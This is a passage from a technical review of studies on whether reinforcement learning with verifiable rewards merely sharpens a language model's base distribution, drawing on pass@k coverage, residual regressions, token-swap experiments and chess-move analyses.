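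All the base models here had already had some post-training. In the first five rows, they were Qwen models fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The Phi-4 run started from an earlier reasoning model, and the OLMo run started from a checkpoint that had already been through DPO.

Every model lost more problems than it gained. The difference is much too large to be chance for ProRL, but it could easily be sampling noise for Phi-4 (16 gains, 23 losses) and OLMo (83 gains, 104 losses). Like the crossing curves, the losses are evidence against a pure correctness tilt and are consistent with a power above 1.

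The gains contradict the claim that training never produces anything new, but only in a limited sense. Wu and colleagues found the clearest gains in puzzles such as rolling dice and colouring graphs. The base model rarely solved these in one attempt, but its pass@k rose steadily with more samples, so it could already produce correct solutions. Wu and colleagues suggest that training combined skills the base model already had, or taught it to give answers in the required format. Raising the base distribution to a power could account for either effect if the newly successful responses were already more likely than most individual failures.

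Which problems a model can solve also depends on the training objective. Wu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with supervised fine-tuning and another with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on the same problems. They then tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks with 256 samples per problem. The fine-tuned copy solved 101 problems that the base model did not and lost 50 that the base model had solved, while the DAPO copy gained 48 and lost 112. Neither result shows whether the trained model is a power of the base distribution, but the contrast suggests that the narrowing comes from reinforcement learning rather than from further training in general.

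### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one about 64% of the time. Lucky guesses could therefore exaggerate what a base model can do at large k.

Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand. On the hardest problems that the models solved in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model had at least one soundly reasoned solution to 24 of 25, and the RLVR model to 23 of 25. For AIME24, they removed problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning. Of the hardest remaining problems, the base model had sound solutions to five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the RLVR model to four of six. Luck therefore doesn't explain all of the base model's coverage, but these samples are small.

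In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the same check on a larger scale. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, using a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, that counts a response only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning in each response several times.

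The base model caught up with the tuned model on ordinary pass@k, as usual. The tuned model stayed ahead on the stricter score for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 samples. Its lead was less clear on MATH500 and AMC23, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

The result depends on the judge. A judge that sometimes accepted bad reasoning would tend to help the base model at large k, since wrongly accepting one response is enough to count a problem as solved. But Wen and colleagues required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a judge could also reject a base model's correct but terse solutions. They checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand, which reduces the risk of such errors but doesn't rule them out.

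If the judge is reliable, the RLVR model produced sound solutions within 1,024 samples to some problems for which the base model had produced none. This weakens the loose claim that nothing new appears after RLVR. The result is still consistent with the RLVR model being a power of the base distribution, since taking a power could make sound solutions common enough to detect if they were already more likely than most of the flawed ones.

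Wen and colleagues also found that, among responses with correct answers, the share with sound reasoning grew during training. A tilt that rewards only the answer would multiply the probability of all these responses by the same factor and leave that share unchanged. So if the judge was equally accurate throughout, training did more than apply this tilt.

### Reinforcement learning straight after pretraining

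In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the loss of coverage depends on what happens before reinforcement learning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO directly to intermediate checkpoints. At the checkpoint after only 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints failed to improve, depending on the random seed.

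When the researchers first fine-tuned a checkpoint on worked solutions, pass@32 rose a lot, then fell slightly during the reinforcement learning stage that followed (GRPO). They suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving reinforcement learning to refine them. The measured effect of reinforcement learning therefore depends on which checkpoint counts as the base.

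This result is good evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning always trades coverage for accuracy, but the trained model could still be a power of its base distribution. At 32 samples the detection limit is about 9%, so a solution that looks new could have had a probability of several percent under the base model. Many RLVR models in Yue and colleagues' experiments were still ahead of their base models at 32 samples. Bansal and colleagues also gave the pretrained checkpoints eight worked examples in the prompt and the trained models none, and GRPO included a reward for correct formatting, so some of the gain may come from learning to give answers in the expected form.

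### Does longer training recover what was lost?

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* explains how coverage could first shrink and later expand. For a single choice among tokens, the expected change in token v's score under a GRPO-style update is

η π(v) [(1 − π(v)) A(v) − Σ π(u) A(u)],

where η is the learning rate, π is the current probability, A is the advantage (how much better than average a token's reward is), and the sum covers all other tokens u. The factor π(v) means that rare tokens change slowly.

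Suppose a familiar token has probability 0.59 and leads to a correct answer 70% of the time. A better token has probability 0.01 and always succeeds, and a bad one has probability 0.40 and always fails. At first, the familiar token's score rises about 28 times as fast as the better one's, so the better token falls further behind. Once the bad token's probability has dropped to about zero and the others have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the familiar token is slightly worse than average, so its score starts to fall while the better token's rises.

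The first stage looks like sharpening. The second can't be a power of the base distribution if the better token eventually becomes more likely than the familiar one, because each token is a complete response in this one-token setting, and the order of their probabilities would reverse. The second stage requires the tokens to differ in expected reward. If both always led to correct answers, the reward would not favour the rarer one. The paper demonstrates the two stages in a toy model, which shows that the mechanism is possible but not that large models reach the second stage.

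According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL's developers thought earlier RLVR experiments might have covered too few subjects and stopped before real exploration began. They tried to train for long enough, and added several measures to GRPO to keep the model exploring, including a KL penalty with a periodically reset reference model. But in counts by Wu and colleagues, both versions of ProRL lost more problems than they gained. Version 2 gained 12 more problems than version 1 and also lost 12 more.

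Wu and colleagues also followed a shorter DAPO run from the same base model as ProRL. Between steps 30 and 300, the number of lost problems on the OlympiadBench mathematics benchmark rose from 22 to 61, and the number gained fell from 13 to 5. The run shows no recovery, although 300 steps may be too few to reach a second stage.

Results for AceReason-Nemotron also conflict. According to Wen and colleagues, its developers reported an advantage over the base model that lasted to 1,024 samples, especially on version 6 of LiveCodeBench. Wu and colleagues used 2,048 samples on the same benchmark and found that the 7-billion-parameter version solved one problem that the base model did not, but failed to solve two that the base model did.

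Help from a stronger model can expand coverage more clearly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find problems near or beyond the model's limit, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Yue and colleagues found that the pass@k curve of a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed above that of its base model. In both cases the teacher supplied information that the base model may not have had, so the gains contradict the loose claim for post-training as a whole but not for reinforcement learning alone. A higher pass@256 also doesn't by itself rule out that the post-trained model is a power of its base distribution.

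### Chat-tuned models and a stricter test

None of these studies compares a preference-tuned chat model with its pretrained base. The closest is the OLMo comparison, which begins after DPO, so it measures only the final RLVR stage. Comparing only the pretrained and finished models could also be misleading, because coverage may look almost unchanged if supervised fine-tuning adds some solutions and reinforcement learning removes others. Open-ended requests also raise the grouping problem described earlier, because no program can check the answers.

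Researchers could run a stricter test when both models' token probabilities are available. An exponent above 1 raises the probability only of responses whose base likelihood exceeds the threshold described earlier. Researchers could use both models to score each solution that only the tuned model produced, along with the base model's failed attempts at the same problem. If the solution gained probability while a failed attempt with a higher base likelihood lost probability, the tuned model is not a sharpened power of its base on that prompt.

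## What the residuals show about what training changed

When a power of the base model doesn't fit, the errors may still have a pattern. For response y to prompt x, the residual is

e(y) = log q(y | x) − α log p(y | x) − c(x),

where p is the base model, q is the tuned model, α is the fitted exponent and c(x) is the fitted constant for the prompt. Under an exact power, c(x) equals −log Z(x) and every residual is zero. A residual of 2 nats means that the response is about 7.4 times as likely as the fitted line predicts.

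### The link to reward

The optimum of a reward with a KL penalty is log q = ℓ + r/β − log Z, where ℓ is the base log-likelihood. For each prompt, least squares can split the scaled reward into a part that is linear in ℓ and a remainder u that is uncorrelated with it:

r(y)/β = b ℓ(y) + d + u(y).

Substituting this into the optimum gives

log q(y | x) = (1 + b) ℓ(y) + (d − log Z) + u(y).

A regression on ℓ therefore has slope 1 + b and residual u, the part of the scaled reward that base likelihood doesn't predict. The predictable part contributes b to the exponent.

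In the earlier four-response example, A and C are correct, and the tilt adds ln 4, or 1.39, to their scores before rescaling. The fitted slope is 1.63, and the residuals are 0.32 for A, −0.88 for B, 0.76 for C and −0.19 for D. A's residual is less than half of C's, although both earned the same reward. A was already the most likely response, so the slope accounts for more of its gain. The average gap between correct and wrong residuals is 1.08, which understates the true gap of 1.39.

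Any tuned model, even one with random damage to its weights, is optimal for the reward β log[q(y)/p(y)], so we can't infer from this reward what the developers were rewarding. Treating a residual as a reward is useful only if the residual matches something we can measure separately, such as correctness.

### Sorting residuals by cause

Averaging the residuals separately for correct and wrong responses, or for long and short ones, understates the effect of any such feature that correlates with base likelihood. Adding the feature to the regression recovers its full effect, unless it is so closely related to base likelihood that the regression can't separate them. For example, suppose every token has a log-probability of exactly −0.3 nats under the base model, and training adds 0.03 nats per token. The fitted exponent is then 0.9 and every residual is zero, so a preference for longer responses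 looks the same as flattening.

To sort the residuals by position or token type, we can split the log-probabilities into one term per token, log q − α log p. If q is exactly a power of p at the response level, these terms are generally nonzero because of the lookahead factor, but they add up to −log Z(x) for every response. A large term at one token is therefore evidence against q being a power of p only if the other terms in the response don't offset it.

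| Cause | Pattern in the residuals |
|---|---|
| Reward for correctness | Higher for correct responses, with no differences left within either group once the regression includes correctness |
| Style | Higher for responses with a certain tone or wording, whether right or wrong |
| Format | Large terms at a few markers, mostly near the start and end |
| Length | A steady rise or fall with the number of tokens |
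| Refusals | High for refusals of some kinds of request, but not for refusals of harmless ones |
| Different exponents for different prompts | Straight lines in base log-likelihood that rise on some prompts and fall on others, and vanish when each prompt has its own exponent |
| Noise | No pattern that survives a second round of scoring |

The experiments below concern mathematics and chess, so they don't test the patterns that style and refusals would leave in a chat-tuned model.

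Sorting by difficulty is useful because a group of responses that all earn the same reward gives GRPO no training signal. In one run by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 234 of 600 groups were like this. If every group for a prompt is like this, any change in the model's responses to that prompt must come from training on other prompts.

### How few positions change

*Sparse but Critical* compares Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR-trained versions of it, SimpleRL, which used GRPO, and another that used DAPO. It measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the trained and base models' next-token distributions at each position in the trained model's responses to AIME 2024. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions.

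Changes at a few positions can still add up. If 2% of the tokens in a 1,000-token response each gain 1 nat of log-probability, the whole response becomes almost 500 million times as likely.

Sparse change isn't evidence against a power either, because the base model is nearly certain of most tokens and sharpening barely affects those positions. Squaring probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, for instance, gives a divergence of only 0.003. The positions that did change are more informative because, as noted earlier, the top token changed at most of those with a divergence above 0.1. A token-level power can't change the top token, and a response-level power can do so only through the lookahead factor.

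Only about 5% of the DAPO model's new top tokens had a base probability below 1%, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. SimpleRL mostly changed positions where the base model was uncertain, while DAPO also overrode some confident predictions. DAPO has no KL penalty and a looser upper limit on each update, so the pattern depends partly on the training recipe.

Average divergence was highest at the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end. The researchers link the early changes to the choice of approach and the late ones to answer format and stopping. Token type was a poor predictor of where changes occurred. The word "the" was among the most common tokens at changed positions, but most of its occurrences were at positions that had barely changed.

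### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether these positions matter, the researchers had the base model write responses but drew the next token from the trained model wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. They also did the reverse, inserting base-model tokens into the trained model's responses. The table gives the average number and share of tokens that actually changed per response.

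| Test and trained model | Trained model's tokens in base responses | Base model's tokens in trained responses |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 tokens (3.9%) raised accuracy from 8.2% to over 25% | 29 tokens (5.0%) lowered it from 25.5% to under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 tokens (7.8%) raised it from 8.2% to over 44% | 173 tokens (10.1%) lowered it from 44.8% to under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 tokens (1.5%) raised it from 5.3% to over 14% | 31 tokens (4.7%) lowered it from 12.7% to under 4% |
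| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 tokens (6.5%) raised it from 5% to over 33% | 181 tokens (9.9%) lowered it from 32% to under 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the researchers allowed more swaps, and even the first few had a measurable effect. The inserted base tokens mostly looked reasonable to a human reader, so the harm didn't come from obvious mistakes.

These results show that a small share of token choices accounts for most of the gain. They don't show that the base model could make those choices alone, because the procedure uses the trained model at every position. They also don't rule out sharpening, since a power of the base distribution would favour different tokens at some uncertain positions too. The earlier control by Zhang, Lu and colleagues gives more direct evidence on this point. In that control, the base model's own top tokens produced only part of the gain.

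### What the sign of the change adds

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses the signed difference Δ = log q − log p for each token, which is the token's residual term with α fixed at 1. The KL divergence at a position is the average of Δ over tokens drawn from the trained model, so it has one value per position, as does entropy. If training changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, Δ is 0.59 for the first token and −1.61 for the second, while the KL divergence is 0.37 whichever token the model draws.

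In three pairs of base and trained models, histograms of entropy and KL divergence were nearly the same for text from either model, but Δ had a negative tail for the base model's text and a positive tail for the trained model's. Some of this contrast is guaranteed, since each model tends to give its own samples higher probability than the other model does.

A replacement experiment gives better evidence that Δ is useful. The base model drew each token, and the trained model redrew it if Δ was below a threshold. Replacing about 10% of tokens this way was enough to match the trained model's AIME 2024 accuracy. Selecting tokens by KL divergence took more replacements, selecting by entropy took more still, and selecting at random raised accuracy much more slowly. Part of Δ's advantage is that it avoids unnecessary replacements. In the two-token example, a rule based on KL divergence would redraw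 the token even when the base model had already picked the one that training favoured.

The researchers also found that tokens with a large positive Δ tended to have low base probabilities, which they attribute to the size of the updates. For a token with probability π, the gradient with respect to the model's token scores is proportional to 1 − π, so unlikely tokens get larger updates when they appear. But some of this pattern would arise simply because a probability can't exceed 1. A token that starts at 0.9 can gain at most 0.11 nats, and only tokens below 0.37 can gain a full nat.

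In another experiment, the researchers pushed the trained model further in the same direction by multiplying its next-token probabilities by exp(γΔ) and rescaling. With γ = 0.1, applying this at 5.2% of positions raised the DAPO model's AIME 2024 accuracy from 52.5% to 55.3%, a gain of less than one problem in a set of 30. The result also doesn't show whether training applied a reward tilt or sharpened the base distribution. The method would raise the exponent from α to α + γ(α − 1) if the trained model were a token-level power of the base, and would strengthen the tilt if training had applied a reward tilt at each token. Lowering the trained model's temperature at the same positions would help distinguish these two explanations.

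Opposite ways of weighting tokens during training have both improved accuracy, so these gains are weak evidence that the most changed tokens are the most important. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *Sparse but Critical* reports average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks of 42.5% for ordinary DAPO, 45.1% with more weight on tokens whose distributions had just changed a lot, and 44.9% with more weight on those that had changed little. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* similarly reports 42.1% for ordinary DAPO, 43.8% with more weight on unlikely tokens, and 43.1% with more weight on likely ones.

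### Chess moves by difficulty

Shen and colleagues sorted held-out chess positions by what happened to the correct move between the SFT checkpoint and the RL model. Three of their categories help separate a power of the move distribution from a correctness tilt:

| Category | What happened | Power above 1 | Correctness tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth amplification | The correct move was already in the top three and gained probability | Possible | Possible |
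| Tail discovery | The correct move rose from outside the top three, with a probability below 5%, into the top three | Impossible | Possible |
| Wrong-mode amplification | The correct move stayed outside the top three, and the initial favourite, a wrong move, gained probability | Possible | Impossible |

On easy puzzles, RL mostly amplified correct moves that the SFT model already favoured. On harder ones, both tail discovery and wrong-mode amplification became more common. Neither a power nor a tilt can explain both, which fits the low ExplainedSharp scores reported earlier. Wrong-mode amplification is the better evidence for a sharpening component, because a reward for correctness that acted on each position separately would never raise the probability of a wrong move. These positions were held out, so the change must have come from training on other puzzles.

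One hard puzzle shows how much the choice of base matters. The pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. SFT spread the probability over many moves but still gave the correct one little. During RL the correct move became the most probable, though a wrong move kept substantial probability.

The tail-discovery category can exaggerate how much changed. If the correct move rises from 3% to 5% and overtakes a move that falls from 4% to 2%, the position counts as a discovery even though the model will still almost always play something else. The sampling noise described earlier can also reorder moves this close in probability. Counting how often correct moves fell out of the top three would help check for this, because noise would push moves in both directions.

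After RL, the reasoning traces included the correct move more often, and the model more often chose the best move it had considered, which may explain why correct moves became more likely. The searches became broader but not deeper, and the model still struggled to find long winning lines. A residual for the final move combines these changes, so it can't show whether the model became better at proposing moves or at choosing between them.

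### Training for likelihood or for correctness

We can also separate the parts by training for one at a time. Mittal and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning procedure with two rewards, one for correct answers and the other for log-likelihood under the starting model. Neither version had a KL penalty, so a model maximizes the likelihood reward by always giving the most likely response. This is the limit of a power of the starting model's distribution as the exponent grows. All three starting models were already instruction-tuned. The table gives accuracy at the best and last checkpoints.

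| Starting model and test | Before training | Likelihood reward, best | Likelihood reward, last | Correctness reward, best | Correctness reward, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH500 | 38.2% | 40.9% | 1.9% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MATH500 | 58.3% | 63.5% | 19.6% | 66.8% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, AIME 2024 | 29.5% | 35.4% | 12.0% | 43.4% | 40.9% |

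The likelihood reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, so the problem was the objective, not the optimiser. Training toward finite powers, with exponents of 1.25, 2 and 4, reached at most 44.6%, 63.4% and 35.2% accuracy on the three tests.

Much of the collapse came from short responses. When Mittal and colleagues trained on responses of a fixed length and ignored the end-of-text token, Llama scored 44.5% and Qwen2.5 scored 60.0% at the last checkpoint with the likelihood reward. Training with the correctness reward under the same rule still scored about 6 points higher, so length doesn't explain the whole difference.

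They also combined the two by rewarding correctness and penalising divergence from a power of the starting model. The optimum is proportional to p(y)^α exp(r(y)/β). Its residual is the same u as before, whatever the value of α, because the power changes only the slope. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, the last checkpoints scored:

| β | α = 1 | α = 1.25 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36.9% | 36.3% | 31.4% | 24.1% |
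| 0.0001 | 45.3% | 44.2% | 44.4% | 40.1% |

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, it gets a bonus of 100 nats at the optimum when β = 0.01 and 10,000 nats when β = 0.0001. If a short wrong response is 30 nats likelier than a correct one, an exponent of 4 raises its advantage to 120 nats, which outweighs the smaller bonus but not the larger one. With the larger bonus, the exponent mainly affects which correct response the model prefers, which accuracy doesn't measure.

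These experiments are good evidence that a likelihood reward can't replace a correctness reward, especially on hard problems. They don't show how far the correctness-trained models are from powers of their starting models, because they compare accuracy rather than the probabilities of particular responses.

The comparison with power sampling is less reliable. At an exponent of 4, the sampler scored 65.8% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-3B, close to the correctness-trained model, but only 27.6% on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-4B, below ordinary sampling. A control suggests a problem with the sampler, because at an exponent of 1 it should match ordinary sampling but scored 47.7% instead of 58.3% on MATH500 and 22.4% instead of 29.5% on AIME 2024. Its poor AIME result may have little to do with sharpening.

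### Sharpening a model after GRPO

If GRPO had already sharpened a model as much as was useful, further sharpening should not help. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested this on a GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it further with their whole-response sharpening method, using a target exponent of 4 and no correctness reward.

| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.25% | 59.25% |
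| GRPO | 64.00% | 71.00% |
| GRPO, then sharpening | 73.25% | 79.38% |
| Sharpening only | 73.25% | 86.50% |

Sharpening added 9.25 points on MATH500 after GRPO, so GRPO had not already provided that gain. The researchers conclude that the two methods are complementary, but the last row weakens that conclusion because sharpening alone reached the same MATH500 score and a higher GSM8K score. GRPO therefore added nothing to the final result on these tests.

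The scores also come from sampling at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature alone gave the untrained model a large gain, so doing the same with the GRPO model might have produced some of the 9.25 points without more training.

Results on 60 AIME problems give better evidence that combining GRPO with sharpening helps. Within four attempts, GRPO alone solved 13, sharpening alone solved 12, and GRPO followed by sharpening solved 19. On a single attempt, though, the combination scored 12.9% and each method alone scored 10.8%, a difference of about one problem.

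### When a residual reflects a new ability

Formatting changes can produce much larger residuals than better reasoning does, so a large residual is not by itself evidence of a new ability. Suppose a pretrained model ends its answers with a certain marker once in a million times, and tuning raises this to 90%. Answers with the marker gain 13.7 nats of log-probability and answers without it lose 2.3, a gap of 16 nats. Suppose tuning also makes the model choose the right method 60% of the time instead of 30%. Responses with the right method gain 0.69 nats and those with the wrong one lose 0.56, a gap of only 1.25. If we score equal numbers of all four kinds of response, the marker accounts for over 99% of the variance between them, even though the change in method doubled the model's success rate.

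The residual can therefore be small even when training made an important change, especially when the change affects one early choice and the rest of the response follows from it. Accuracy can increase substantially even when the residual is zero, as the earlier examples of exact powers showed.

Token swaps can help distinguish these cases. Researchers could swap only markers and stylistic tokens between the two models, then only the remaining tokens with large residual terms, and compare each set with the same number of random swaps. They would need to grade the answers by content, because a strict answer checker can mistake a change of format for better reasoning. If the swaps that affect the grades involve the method or steps of a solution, the residual reflects a change in how the model solves problems. Whether the ability is new also depends on how often the base model succeeds over many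 attempts, which the residual doesn't measure.
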